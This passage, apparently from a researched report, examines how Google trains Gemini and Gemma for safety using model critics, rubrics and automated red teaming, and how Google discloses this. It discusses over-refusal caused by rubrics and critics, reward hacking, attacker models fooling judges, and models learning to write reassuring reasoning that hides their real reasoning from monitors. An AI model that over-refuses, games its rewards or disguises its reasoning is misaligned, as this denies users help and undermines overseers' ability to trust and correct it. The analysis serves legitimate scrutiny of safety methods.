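2. Help: 0 points for refusing a request that the policy allows, 1 for a partial answer, and 2 for a full answer.
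3. Tone: 0 points for accusing or lecturing the user, 1 for a neutral tone, and 2 for a respectful and friendly one.

The model in training writes four responses, none of which violates the policy. One curtly says it will not help anybody make toxic gas. Another apologises warmly and says it cannot discuss chemicals. A third warns the user that poisoning people is a crime, then mentions that bleach and ammonia are a bad combination. The last lists the common combinations to avoid, explains that they give off poisonous fumes, and advises getting into fresh air if any are mixed.

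| Response | Help | Tone | Grade (help + tone) | Grade with help counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm refusal | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial answer with a lecture | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Full, friendly answer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose a human rater sees only the warm refusal and the partial answer, and prefers the partial answer. The preference record contains the question, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for it. The rater may have disliked the lecture but valued the information. The reward model has to infer such reasons from many records, and it may infer them wrongly.

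A preference label is also only relative. A rater shown the two refusals has to choose one, and the label doesn't record that both were bad. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same limit, because adding 10 points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. The critic grades each response on its own, so a grade of 0 marks a response as a failure even if the alternatives were no better.

The table also shows how a rubric can go wrong. When help and tone count equally, the warm refusal gets a higher grade than the partial answer. A model trained on these grades could learn to apologise politely whenever it was unsure it could answer fully. A developer who notices this can give help three times the weight of tone, which reverses the order, and regrade the stored responses without new human ratings. If human raters had shown the same preference in thousands of comparisons, the developer would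 have to collect new comparisons to correct it.

Some researchers do publish their criteria. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a paper on safety training for multimodal models, grades helpfulness without regard to safety and gives a simple refusal 0 out of 3. This makes the helpfulness score easy to interpret, but a detailed answer to a dangerous request would get full marks, so developers also need a separate safety score or rule.

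### Checking the critic

Even if a critic needs no new training data, developers still need to check whether it grades correctly. They usually do this by comparing its grades on a set of responses with the grades people have already decided are correct. The Gemini Team does not describe such a check.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the researchers used a prompted model as a safety critic, and its verdicts determined the reward in reinforcement learning, much as in Google's design. They tested the critic on 100 hand-assembled pairs of prompts and responses, with three wordings of its instructions and three runs on each pair. The three versions were accurate 97.6%, 97.6% and 98.0% of the time, so the exact wording made little difference.

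The test is small. More seriously, every pair in it seems to have contained a violation, since the researchers classified 43 pairs as high in severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low, which adds up to 100. If so, the test measured how often the critic misses or misidentifies a violation, but not how often it objects to a harmless answer, which is the error that teaches a model to over-refuse.

*Gemini 2.5* reports some evidence that automated graders make this error. Staff reviewed responses that the automated safety tests had counted against Gemini and found that they were overwhelmingly false positives or not serious. Those graders tested finished models and may differ from the critic. Still, a critic that made the same mistakes during training would repeatedly push the model away from acceptable answers before anyone reviewed the results.

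Two other weaknesses are harder to detect with a fixed test set. The first is reward hacking, in which the model in training may learn to produce bad responses that score highly and that the test set doesn't cover. The second is that the critic, if it is itself a Gemini model, probably shares some of the trained model's gaps in knowledge. If both models lack the information that two cleaning products are dangerous together, the critic can give full marks to an answer that recommends mixing them. Human raters provide some protection against both weaknesses through the reward model, but only if they see the relevant responses and recognize the problem.

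### The design of automated red teaming

The Gemini Team uses automated red teaming to search for failures that fixed test sets miss, and describes it as a game with these participants:

- The **target** is the Gemini model that the team wants to evaluate.
- The **attackers** are prompted Gemini models. They write queries in natural language and try to draw a particular kind of bad response from the target. They have no access to its internal parameters, which makes them more like real users.
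- The **judges** are also Gemini models, some prompted and some fine-tuned for the work. They score the exchanges, for example against a set of policies.

The attackers use the judges' scores as a reward and adjust their queries to raise them. There are many attackers, which presumably helps them find different kinds of failure.

An attacker can aim for a policy violation or an unhelpful response, and the team has extended the system to tone and neutrality. To find needless refusals, attackers have to write harmless queries that the target wrongly treats as dangerous. Developers need these queries to correct over-refusal, and they are hard to collect by looking for violations.

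It is not entirely clear whether the attackers are trained. The team describes them as prompted models, which suggests that their weights stay fixed and that they use the scores only to choose or improve their next attempts. But Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) describes "training AI agents" to find vulnerabilities in other AI systems, drawing on the company's work on game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. The two descriptions may refer to different systems, or the company may have used "training" loosely.

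### What the judges decide

The judges come at the end of the process, but their scores also guide the attackers' search. If a judge misclassifies satire as hate speech, the attackers get high scores for requests for satire and write more of them. If the resulting "failures" go into the training data with refusals as the target responses, Gemini learns to refuse requests for satire. If a judge instead misses a type of real harm, the attackers get no reward for finding it and search elsewhere. The developers would then see few failures of that type and might conclude that the model was safe.

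Other research on automated red teaming shares this problem. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which the Gemini Team cites for its approach, lists as a limitation that automated graders both reward the attacker and help evaluate the results, and notes that much of the literature does the same. An attacker that has learned to fool the grader will therefore look successful in an evaluation that relies on that grader.

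In Google's version, the attackers, target and judges also all come from the Gemini family. All three could miss the same type of harm if Gemini models are poor at recognizing it. Fine-tuned judges may be less prone to this if Google trained them on human verdicts, but the team doesn't describe the judges' training data or report how often they agree with people.

Human red teaming offers some independent evidence. Specialists on Google's Content Adversarial Red Team test its products by hand with help from AI tools. Google reported over 150 exercises by this team in its 2025 progress report. According to the 2026 report, the team completed more than 350 in 2025 alone, with automated techniques in a supporting role. Google has evidently not replaced people with automation here, although it does not compare the failures that the two methods find.

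### Seeds, and guidelines that Gemini writes

The team directs the search by giving attackers and judges various seeds. In the Gemini 1.0 report, seeds were mainly topical keywords for writing queries. They now include policy guidelines, trending topics and past escalations, which are presumably problems reported by users or staff that Google considered serious enough to pass to specialists.

Each type of seed covers something the others miss. Guidelines focus the search on what Google already forbids. Trending topics add subjects that hardly existed when developers assembled the fixed tests, such as a new conspiracy theory or a recent disaster. Google staff help choose the riskiest of these topics. Past escalations let the team check whether an old failure has come back in a slightly different form.

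Some of the guidelines come from policy experts, who work with the team to build their policies into the judges. Gemini writes others, which people review before the team uses them. The team presents this combination as a way to look for both known and unknown problems, since a model can propose rules for situations the experts haven't considered.

This goes a step further than Constitutional AI, where people wrote all the principles. Human review is therefore an important safeguard, but the team mentions it without describing it. A specialist who compares each proposed guideline with the written policy and tests it on examples would catch most bad rules, but someone approving a long list of plausible guidelines might miss them, especially when the fault is something a rule leaves out.

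Suppose Gemini proposes the guideline "Responses should not discuss methods of self-harm." A judge that applies it strictly would penalise a response telling a worried parent which medicines to lock away. A reviewer might approve the guideline in a few seconds without noticing this problem, because it shows up only when someone tries the guideline on a case like this one.

The Gemini 2.5 report does not state whether the guidelines that Gemini writes are also used in the critic's rubrics. If they are, a mistaken guideline could first produce misleading training data and then lead the critic to reward the model for following it.

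### How failures become training data

The team uses the failures that automated red teaming finds to improve both its tests and its training data. For each area, such as helpfulness or tone, it can generate thousands of prompts per hour that lead Gemini to give, for instance, an unsafe or biased response. The team credits the system with discovering new problems before release, helping to develop policies, and shortening the time between finding a problem and fixing it.

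At 2,000 examples an hour, a day's output would be 48,000, more than all the adversarial queries that crowdworkers wrote for Constitutional AI. At that speed, deciding which examples are correct, different from one another and worth training on becomes harder than finding enough of them, because people can't read 48,000 a day.

The Gemini 2.5 report does not explain how examples get from the red-teaming system into training, but the earlier stages suggest two routes. A successful attack provides a query and a bad response. SFT also needs a good response, which the revision recipes and the people who work alongside them supply. Reinforcement learning needs only the query, because the model writes new responses during training and the reward model and critic score them. On this second route, a query could pass from a Gemini attacker to a Gemini critic without a person reading it.

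Google had announced this use of red teaming before it published the report. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Demis Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that Gemini 2.0's reasoning abilities had taken AI-assisted red teaming beyond detecting risks to automatically generating evaluations and training data to reduce them. Google repeated the point in its progress report two months later. The change therefore dates from the 2.0 generation at the latest. The revised Gemini 1.0 report had already listed queries from automated red teaming among its sources, so the new element is probably the degree of automation.

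As evidence of the system's value, the team cites a steady fall in the share of unhelpful responses the system finds, from 9.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But if the team trains Gemini on failures that these attackers find and these judges recognise, Gemini should do better against the same attackers and judges whether or not it has improved for real users. The team does not mention keeping a separate group of attackers or judges for measurement, though Google still runs its held-out assurance tests before each release.

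### Missing quantities

The Gemini 2.5 report gives a rate at which the team can produce examples, but no counts of the SFT examples, human comparisons or critic grades used for safety. It also doesn't give the share of queries and responses that models wrote, or name the versions of Gemini that wrote or judged them. Anthropic published such counts for Constitutional AI, but in a paper about a research method, not a commercial product.

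The lack of published filtering rules is perhaps more important than the lack of totals. A system that produces thousands of examples an hour has to discard some, and the criteria for doing so could matter as much as the recipes. Developers might remove near-duplicates, drop examples on which the judges disagree, or cap each policy category's share, and each choice would produce a different dataset. The only published hints are the references to model-assisted quality control and to covering all policies and common uses.

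The Gemini 2.5 report's section on datasets describes the post-training data as carefully collected and vetted, with paired instructions and responses in several media, human preferences, and data on using tools. It does not mention that models wrote any of this data. The recipes, the critic and the red-teaming system appear only in the later sections on post-training and safety, so a reader who stopped at the datasets section could be misled about where the data came from.

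### Gemini 1.5 and 2.0

The Gemini 2.5 report says little about how Google trained Gemini 1.5 for safety. It describes the two generations' post-training data as similar and notes that 1.5 also used distillation for its smaller models. It says post-training has advanced considerably since Google announced Gemini 1.5, with more use of the model itself, more computing power for reinforcement learning, and more model-generated rewards. This suggests that model judgment played a smaller part in 1.5, but the report does not say whether 1.5 had a critic.

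Judging by Google's announcement, safety training for Gemini 2.0 included a critic. Automated red teaming supplied some of the data. During pre-training, the team also introduced a test of how easily developers can steer the model towards different viewpoints and values. The test produces no training examples, but the team found that it helps with alignment in post-training.

The result was mixed. In *Gemini 2.5*, the team calls the 2.0 models substantially safer than the 1.5 models, but acknowledges that they over-refused on a wide variety of harmless requests. For 2.5 it concentrated on helpfulness and following instructions, with the specific aim of reducing those refusals. (It also added training against prompt injection, which is a security measure against hidden instructions in the material that a model reads.)

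Gemini 2.0's over-refusal matters when assessing critics, because Google had promoted the critic as improving how those models handled sensitive prompts. The team does not blame the critic, and the problem may have come from the SFT data, the human preferences, or the balance between the two parts of the reward. But the critic clearly did not prevent it. The team also does not explain which change reduced refusals in 2.5. The published account is consistent with rewriting the rubrics, adding more corrected refusals to the SFT data, or training on the harmless queries that red teaming had shown the model to refuse.

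## Model cards, transparency questionnaires and the dispute over detail

Google DeepMind publishes a model card for almost every Gemini model, but it appears to have published no long technical report on Gemini since *Gemini 2.5*. Most public information about how it trains newer models therefore comes from short documents, which include the model cards, a report on severe risks, a disclosure form under European law, and Google's answers to a questionnaire from academic researchers. The most specific statements about model-generated data often appear outside the sections on data.

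### What the Gemini 2.5 cards leave out

The data paragraph in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists three components of the post-training data: "vetted" instruction data with paired prompts and responses, human preference data, and tool-use data. It does not mention any model-written data. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* opens its data paragraph the same way.

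The model card's description is accurate but incomplete. It is accurate since vetted examples and human preference data can both contain model-written text. The technical report has almost the same paragraph, but the card lacks the report's later sections, which explain how Google generates the data.

One clue appears further down the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, where Google DeepMind lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures. It doesn't define "critic", which a reader could easily take to mean a human reviewer. The card also presents automated red teaming only as a way to evaluate the model, although Google had announced months earlier that it used the technique to generate training data.

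### Synthetic data in the Gemini 3 cards

The Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025 appears to be the first Gemini card to mention AI-generated data. Google DeepMind says the card contains more essential information than earlier ones, and adds a list of sources for the training dataset. The list includes public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed data, user data, data that Google acquires or generates in its business "or directly from its workforce", and "AI-generated synthetic data".

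Those last three words apply to the whole training dataset, so they could refer to mathematical problems with worked solutions, safety data, or both. The card gives no amounts. The mention of the workforce is equally broad, since employees might write model responses or only supply office documents.

The Gemini 3 Pro card lists the same safety measures as the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, including the critic. This is the best evidence in the card that Google trained Gemini 3 Pro for safety in much the same way as Gemini 2.5, but it is fairly weak, because Google DeepMind may have copied a generic list from one card to the next.

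Later cards often refer readers elsewhere for the training data, as the Gemini 3.1 Pro card does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) states in its training dataset entry that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. But developers can add new safety training examples, rewrite a rubric or change the balance of rewards for each release, and a reader cannot tell from "based on" whether they did.

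Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a model that can edit video, lists "diverse synthetic captioning" among the safety measures in pre-training. Google DeepMind explains that the captions help the model represent a wide variety of concepts accurately. They are model-generated safety data in a broad sense, but they are not adversarial queries, policy-compliant responses or ratings.

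Google DeepMind also lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, which may describe the training data differently from the Gemini 3 cards.

### The report that came with Gemini 3 Pro

In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google DeepMind promised a detailed technical report once per model family. It kept that promise for Gemini 2.5, but the Gemini 3 Pro card contains no such promise. Google could have published a long report on Gemini 3 somewhere less prominent, but its European disclosure of July 2026 does not mention one and refers readers to the model cards for details of individual models. Google still uses the longer format for Gemma, as in the Gemma 4 report.

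Gemini 3 Pro came with another document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The Frontier Safety Framework is the company's procedure for checking whether a model is capable enough to cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Google DeepMind had reported the earlier model's results from these checks in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. The July 2026 version of the company's page on the framework linked to a separate report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

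Most of the Gemini 3 Pro report concerns dangerous capabilities, but an addendum contains the most specific statement about generated data in any of the Gemini 3 documents. Gemini 3 Pro writes out its reasoning, which Google DeepMind calls "thoughts", before it answers. Google DeepMind states that it used supervised fine-tuning on examples of these thoughts, and that reasoning models rather than people wrote the examples.

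The statement isn't limited to any subject, so it presumably covers the thoughts in safety examples. The Gemini 1.0 report left unclear whether the reasoning in Google's chain-of-thought recipes became part of the training examples or only helped a model write them. For Gemini 3 Pro, at least some SFT examples did include generated reasoning, but the report doesn't state whether that reasoning discussed the safety policy.

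The addendum also describes the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind penalizes long thoughts to teach the model to reason efficiently. With minor exceptions, it computes all other rewards without looking at the thoughts. The critic therefore probably grades only the final response in most cases, so a model could misread the policy in its thoughts and still earn the full reward if its answer happened to be acceptable.

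Google DeepMind has a good reason to accept this, because it wants to read the thoughts for signs of harmful intentions. A model rewarded for safe-looking thoughts might learn to write reassuring ones that did not reflect its real reasoning. The addendum exists because of this concern, and it mentions the origin of the SFT data only in passing, to show that training had not put much pressure on the thoughts.

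### Summaries required by law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated on 2 July 2026, covers Gemini 3 Pro and later models based on it, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google (2026) published a separate summary for Gemma 4 the same month.

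The form has a section on synthetic data, where the provider is meant to name the models that generated it. Google answers that it relied on "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models". It adds that it may also generate training data with fine-tuned versions of internal models and with models that are not general-purpose.

The first answer is slightly puzzling, because no Gemini 3 model was externally available while Google was training Gemini 3 Pro. The most likely explanation is that Google answered for the whole family. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro could have generated data for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and unreleased versions could have generated some of the data for Gemini 3 Pro. The form has no questions about which model generated data for which, how much each generated or what the data was for, and Google left the space for additional comments empty.

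The form's six headings for data sources closely match the list in the Gemini 3 Pro card, and both documents use the same phrase about Google's business operations and workforce. Although the card came more than seven months earlier, Google DeepMind probably wrote its list with the European form in mind. If so, the law may be why the card mentions synthetic data at all.

California has a similar law, AB 2013. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, the law requires developers of generative AI to disclose their training data publicly by 1 January 2026 and again for each later release. The law firm Goodwin (2025) names Google among the developers the law obviously covers. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, lists the use of synthetic data among the facts that companies should document, and notes that the law has no exemption for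 trade secrets. It is unclear whether Google has published a document specifically for AB 2013 or relies on its model cards.

### Google's answers to the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a regular assessment of how much AI companies disclose, run by researchers from Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The average was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Google was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, and had lost six points since 2024. Some of that loss may reflect a harder test, because the team replaced many indicators and made several of them stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

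Google supplied its own answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many companies declined to do. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised all scores by then and that he left the project.

Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Google earned five of those points, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, and two of the five were for synthetic data. These are the answers that bear most directly on generated safety data:

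| Indicator | Google's answer, in brief | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of acquiring data | Examples only, including human preference data | 0 |
| Sources of new human-generated data | Withheld for safety and security reasons | 0 |
| Instructions to people who create data | A general commitment to give workers verified instructions | 0 |
| Sources of synthetic data | Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.X models | 1 |
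| Purpose of synthetic data | Adversarial queries, revised responses, prompts and sample responses for reward training | 1 |
| Methods of processing data | Removing duplicates, and filtering for safety and quality | 0 |
| Size of the dataset | Withheld, with no reason given | 0 |

The Gemini 2.5 report did not identify the models that wrote its data. In its answer on sources, Google states that it used "previous and current models" from the two families to generate data for training and evaluation, and that this data can include synthetic voices and text conversations. Google doesn't mention safety data specifically. Still, a Gemini 2.5 model trained on text from Gemini 1.5 could have picked up some of the older model's behaviors, including its refusals.

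When asked what the synthetic data was for, Google gave an answer that was almost entirely about safety and came mostly from the Gemini 2.5 report.

Google's two points for synthetic data overstate how much it disclosed. Stanford CRFM accepted the names of model families in place of specific models. The indicator for the purpose of synthetic data covers the five largest sources, but Google did not identify or rank five sources. A company could earn both points without disclosing what share of the data was written by models or how often people checked it, because none of the 20 data indicators covers either.

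Google disclosed considerably more than OpenAI. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records no information from OpenAI on the sources or purpose of synthetic data, and gives the company one point out of 20 for training data overall.

### A sentence that Google did not write

Google's report in the index contains the sentence "Humans do not create new data". If this is Google's own statement, it would contradict the technical reports, in which people write adversarial queries, revise responses and compare answers.

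The researchers, not Google, wrote the sentence. For each indicator, they print the company's answer, their reason for the score, notes on what the question means, and an invented answer that would earn the point. The invented answers are easy to mistake for the company's own because they are in the first person. In this one, the developer also claims to use models to generate new data. Stanford CRFM prints the same text in the same place in OpenAI's report.

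In its answers to the transparency questionnaire, Google mentions human preference data and describes people who probe the model for harmful behaviour and help revise its responses. It also describes its standards for hiring data workers, which include pay above the local living wage. When asked where its new human-generated data comes from, Google withholds the sources but does not deny having any.

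Google could not have given the sample answer under the index's definitions anyway. In its notes, Stanford CRFM puts creating and annotating data in a single category of human work, and it counts human judgments about model-written responses as both human data and model-generated data. Google's preference data therefore belong in both categories, even if people wrote none of the responses.

Google lost the point because it introduced its list with "for example", so the researchers could not tell whether the list was complete. The model cards have the same problem, because Google DeepMind often describes what a dataset "included" without making clear whether it contained anything else.

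### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The public dispute over Google's documentation began when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google still had not published a card a week later.

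Nolan and Kahn compared the delay with three promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than existing ones, covering safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing results. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that companies unable to meet their own voluntary commitments were releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, said nobody would accept a car or plane that went on sale before its maker had investigated its safety.

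The six-page Gemini 2.5 Pro model card appeared about three weeks after the model. Bankston called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until the model's full release. Google called the claim that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a more detailed report would follow when the final models became available.

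The critics have the better case on timing. Safety information is most useful when people start using a model, and Google was already offering this "preview" widely to American college students. If a preview doesn't count as a release, a company can put a model into wide use and postpone its report indefinitely. In Google's defence, a missing card does not show that the company skipped testing. Google published the technical report that summer, and it contained far more about critic models and red teaming than any card.

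However, as Nolan and Kahn describe them, Google's 2023 and 2024 promises concern capabilities, limitations and tests. None commits Google to describing its training data. Google could have kept every promise by publishing a model card on the day of release, even if the card didn't mention that models write safety examples.

Google DeepMind published the Gemini 3 Pro card in the same month as the model, so the complaint about lateness no longer applied. The complaint about detail became more serious because no later technical report supplemented the card. Bankston had also warned that one report per family might leave modified versions undocumented, and that these can behave quite differently from the original. Google DeepMind has since published cards for the later Gemini 3 models, which partly addresses his concern, but the data entries that refer back to earlier cards leave it unresolved.

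### How far the security argument goes

Google's main reason for withholding details about data is security. In its answers to Stanford CRFM, it argues that detailed reporting on datasets can help people carry out privacy attacks and data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to change how a model behaves. Google calls such reporting "a roadmap for attackers to reconstruct, infer or manipulate the training data".

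The argument against disclosing exact details is serious where outsiders can influence the data. Anyone can edit some websites, so an attacker who knew exactly which pages Google uses could insert text before the next crawl. An attacker who knew which contractor writes Google's safety examples could bribe an employee there. Publishing exact examples could also help someone work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

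Google does not apply the argument specifically to adversarial queries, but it could. A full list of these queries would give attackers thousands of prompts that had already worked on some version of Gemini, and show them which tricks Google's developers had not thought of. Publishing the exact wording of a critic's rubric would carry a similar risk, since people could study it for gaps.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers is much weaker for totals and methods of checking. Suppose Google disclosed that models wrote 80% of its adversarial queries and that people reviewed one response in 20. An attacker could do almost nothing with these hypothetical figures, but outsiders could see how much of the safety training depended on Gemini's own judgment. Anthropic published the equivalent counts for Constitutional AI. Google has named the model families that generate its data and outlined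 the recipes, presumably because it considered this safe to publish.

The table applies the argument to particular details. The assessments are not Google's.

| Detail | Does disclosure help an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Websites, contractors and individual training examples | Yes, it shows what to target or imitate |
| Full text of adversarial queries and rubrics | Yes, especially for models still in use |
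| Number of examples in each policy category | Possibly, if it reveals a neglected category |
| Total number of safety examples | Very little |
| Share of queries and responses that models wrote | Very little |
| How often people review generated data | Very little, unless it reveals an unchecked route into training |
| How often the critic agrees with people | Little as an overall figure, more if broken down by type of harm |

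The index asks for the size of the dataset to only one significant figure, but Google declined to give it and gave no reason. Google could argue, as it does about computing power, that several specific numbers together could help "bad actors" work out more about its approach, even if each number is harmless on its own. For safety data, that is a reason to be careful with breakdowns by category or language, but a poor reason to withhold a single rounded total.

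Commercial secrecy would explain more of the gaps. A competitor could learn a lot from Google's filtering rules, its mix of human and generated examples, and how it combines the critic's grades with the reward model's scores. Google cites competition when it withholds figures on computing power and cost, but not when it withholds information about data. The Seoul commitments, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, allow companies to protect sensitive commercial information about how they carry out safety evaluations, but only where disclosure would do harm out of proportion to its benefit to society. Applying the same standard to its safety data would require Google to explain why each withheld detail is worth more to competitors than to the public.

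## The Gemma reports compared with the Gemini reports

The Gemma technical reports contain less about safety data than the Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 reports, and they supply little of what the recent Gemini cards leave out. The Gemma Team often mentions generated data, but nearly always when discussing post-training in general, and it rarely states whether any of that data was for safety.

Safety training arguably matters more for Gemma than for Gemini, because the behaviour Gemma learned in training is the main safeguard that comes with its weights. Google can add filters to Gemini in its own products and replace a version that misbehaves, but people who download Gemma can run it without filters, and Google cannot recall their copies. *Gemma* calls the release irreversible and acknowledges that the team cannot prevent people from retraining the model for malicious purposes.

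### Choosing the training mixture for Gemma 1

For SFT, the Gemma Team used English prompt-response pairs, some written by people and some synthetic. It does not give the proportions, name the model that wrote the synthetic pairs, or say that any of them contained adversarial queries or policy-compliant responses. Google may have reused safety data from Gemini 1.0, since the team describes Gemma's training recipes as inspired by Gemini's and thanks the Gemini Safety team for its support. But the Gemma Team does not mention Gemini 1.0's constitution recipe.

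*Gemma* does mention constitutions, but for a different purpose. A larger model's side-by-side comparisons helped the team choose its SFT mixture. The team had this judge reason step by step and follow rubrics and constitutions to bring its choices closer to human preferences. The team also built separate sets of held-out prompts to see how a mixture affected particular abilities, including instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. It has not published the judge's instructions, so the judge may have applied Google's safety policy to the safety prompts or only a general idea of a good answer.

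Suppose that a model trained on a mixture with 5% safety examples wins 55% of its comparisons on safety and 52% on instruction following, and that raising the share to 15% changes these win rates to 70% on safety and 44% on instruction following. The judge provides the win rates, but someone still has to decide whether the gain in safety is worth the loss in instruction following. The team states that it chose the final mixture to improve helpfulness while minimising harms related to safety and hallucination, but it does not explain how it weighed these aims against each other.

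The judge helped to select mixtures, while people provided the preference labels, so it influenced the training data as a whole rather than individual labels. If developers compare eight mixtures, thousands of verdicts lead to a single choice, whereas each verdict from a judge that labels preference pairs affects the reward model. The choice of mixture can still do harm, because a judge that rated refusals too highly would favour the mixture with the most refusals, and the model would then train on all of them.

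The team also used a large model as an automatic rater during RLHF, partly to reduce reward hacking. The reward model's score can't reveal this problem, because it rises whether the responses are improving or only exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If the score keeps rising while the separate rater picks the new model's responses less and less often, the developers can stop training or change the training settings. This check would fail if the rater and the reward model shared a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers.

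### The teacher's responses in Gemma 2

*Gemma 2* (2024) is more specific about where the SFT responses came from. The prompts were a mix of synthetic and real ones, and a larger "teacher" model wrote most of the responses. Some of the prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, but the team did not use the original responses.

A collection of that kind almost certainly includes users who were trying to make a chatbot misbehave, so it could have supplied real adversarial queries. The team does not say whether it looked for or removed such prompts, or whether the teacher answered the adversarial queries in the same way as the others. The statement that most responses were synthetic covers the whole SFT dataset, and the safety examples may have been different. The statement would still be true if, for example, safety examples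 made up 3% of the data and people wrote all of them.

The team does not name the teacher. In pre-training, the team aimed to distil the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into the 9-billion-parameter model. But its account of SFT does not distinguish between sizes, and if it covers all three, the 27-billion model also had a larger teacher. That teacher was probably a Gemini model, since no Gemma model was big enough. The team describes the reward model as an order of magnitude larger than the model in training, or about 270 billion parameters for the largest Gemma 2, which also suggests that the team used a Gemini model.

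The team trained this reward model on "labelled" preference data but does not say who labelled it. People most likely did, because the team calls the procedure RLHF and describes it as similar to the one for Gemma 1.1, an update of the first models. But a model could have labelled some of the examples, which would make those AI-rated preference data.

At the end of post-training, the team averaged the weights of the models from the SFT and RLHF phases. The finished model therefore probably keeps more of what it learned from the teacher's responses, including their faults, than a model taken straight from RLHF would.

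The safety section of *Gemma 2* lists six categories of harm. Its only sentence on safety training says that the team used both SFT and RLHF to steer the model away from undesirable behaviour. The team does not mention synthetic data there. Synthetic adversarial queries appear only in the section on testing. The team gave the finished models many of these queries, and human raters decided whether each answer broke the policy. The team does not report training on the queries or the raters' verdicts, though a reader could easily mistake this passage for a description of training data.

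### Distillation and rewards in Gemma 3

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) no longer uses the word "synthetic" in its account of instruction tuning. It describes post-training as an improved form of distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, together with reinforcement learning. The teacher had already gone through post-training, so it had probably received safety training of its own. The report does not name the teacher, give a source for the prompts, or state whether the teacher wrote responses for the smaller model, supplied output probabilities, or did both.

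For reinforcement learning, the team used a version of BOND. This method trains a model to write, in one attempt, the kind of answer it would get by writing several and keeping the one with the highest reward. The model therefore produces its own training responses and learns to imitate those with higher rewards.

The team used several rewards to improve abilities such as reasoning and coding "while minimizing model harmfulness". It names these sources of reward:

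- reward models that learned from human feedback, with the weights of several such models averaged into one
- the results of running the code that the model writes
- correct answers to mathematical problems.

Running code and checking math answers reveal very little about whether an answer is harmful. Of the rewards on this list, only the reward models could have taught Gemma 3 much about safety, and they depended on human judgment. The list may be incomplete, because the Gemma Team introduces it with the word "includes". Google may also have used a critic like the one for Gemini 2.0, but the team does not mention one.

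The safety section repeats the policy categories and the sentence about SFT and RLHF from the previous report. The testing procedure, which uses synthetic adversarial queries and human raters, is also the same.

Google's model card for Gemma 3 adds that Google filtered out child sexual abuse material at several stages of data preparation, used automated methods to remove certain personal information, and filtered for quality and safety in line with its policies. These steps reduce what a model can learn from harmful documents, but they do not create examples of how to respond to a harmful request.

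### Undescribed mitigations in Gemma 4

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives the shortest account of instruction tuning of the four. It describes the approach as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. It does not mention a teacher, a reward model, human feedback or model judges. The team probably still used most of these, but the word "similar" does not establish that it used any particular one.

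The safety section gives even less detail. The team mentions "train-time mitigations" that align the model with Google's safety policies but does not describe them. Its two previous reports at least named SFT and RLHF there. The team adds that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini models, which leaves open whether the two families share any training data.

The lists of harms in the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports also include medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, and the disclosure of personal information that could lead to harm. The Gemma 4 list includes neither, and the team does not explain why, although it still filters certain personal information out of the training data. If the shorter list also determined which responses counted as unsafe during training, bad medical advice might have gone unnoticed. Google may equally have covered it elsewhere,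 such as in its work on factual accuracy.

The team does not say who or what wrote the reasoning in the thinking mode's training examples. Google may well have used reasoning models, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, and some of the examples may have contained reasoning about safety.

Google's European disclosure on Gemma 4, dated 31 July 2026, fills part of the gap. Google states that the post-training data included instruction-tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data. It also names the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data, but does not say what that data was used for. Gemma 4's pre-training data has a cut-off of January 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Since the released Gemini 3 models came after the cut-off, most of their data probably went into post-training.

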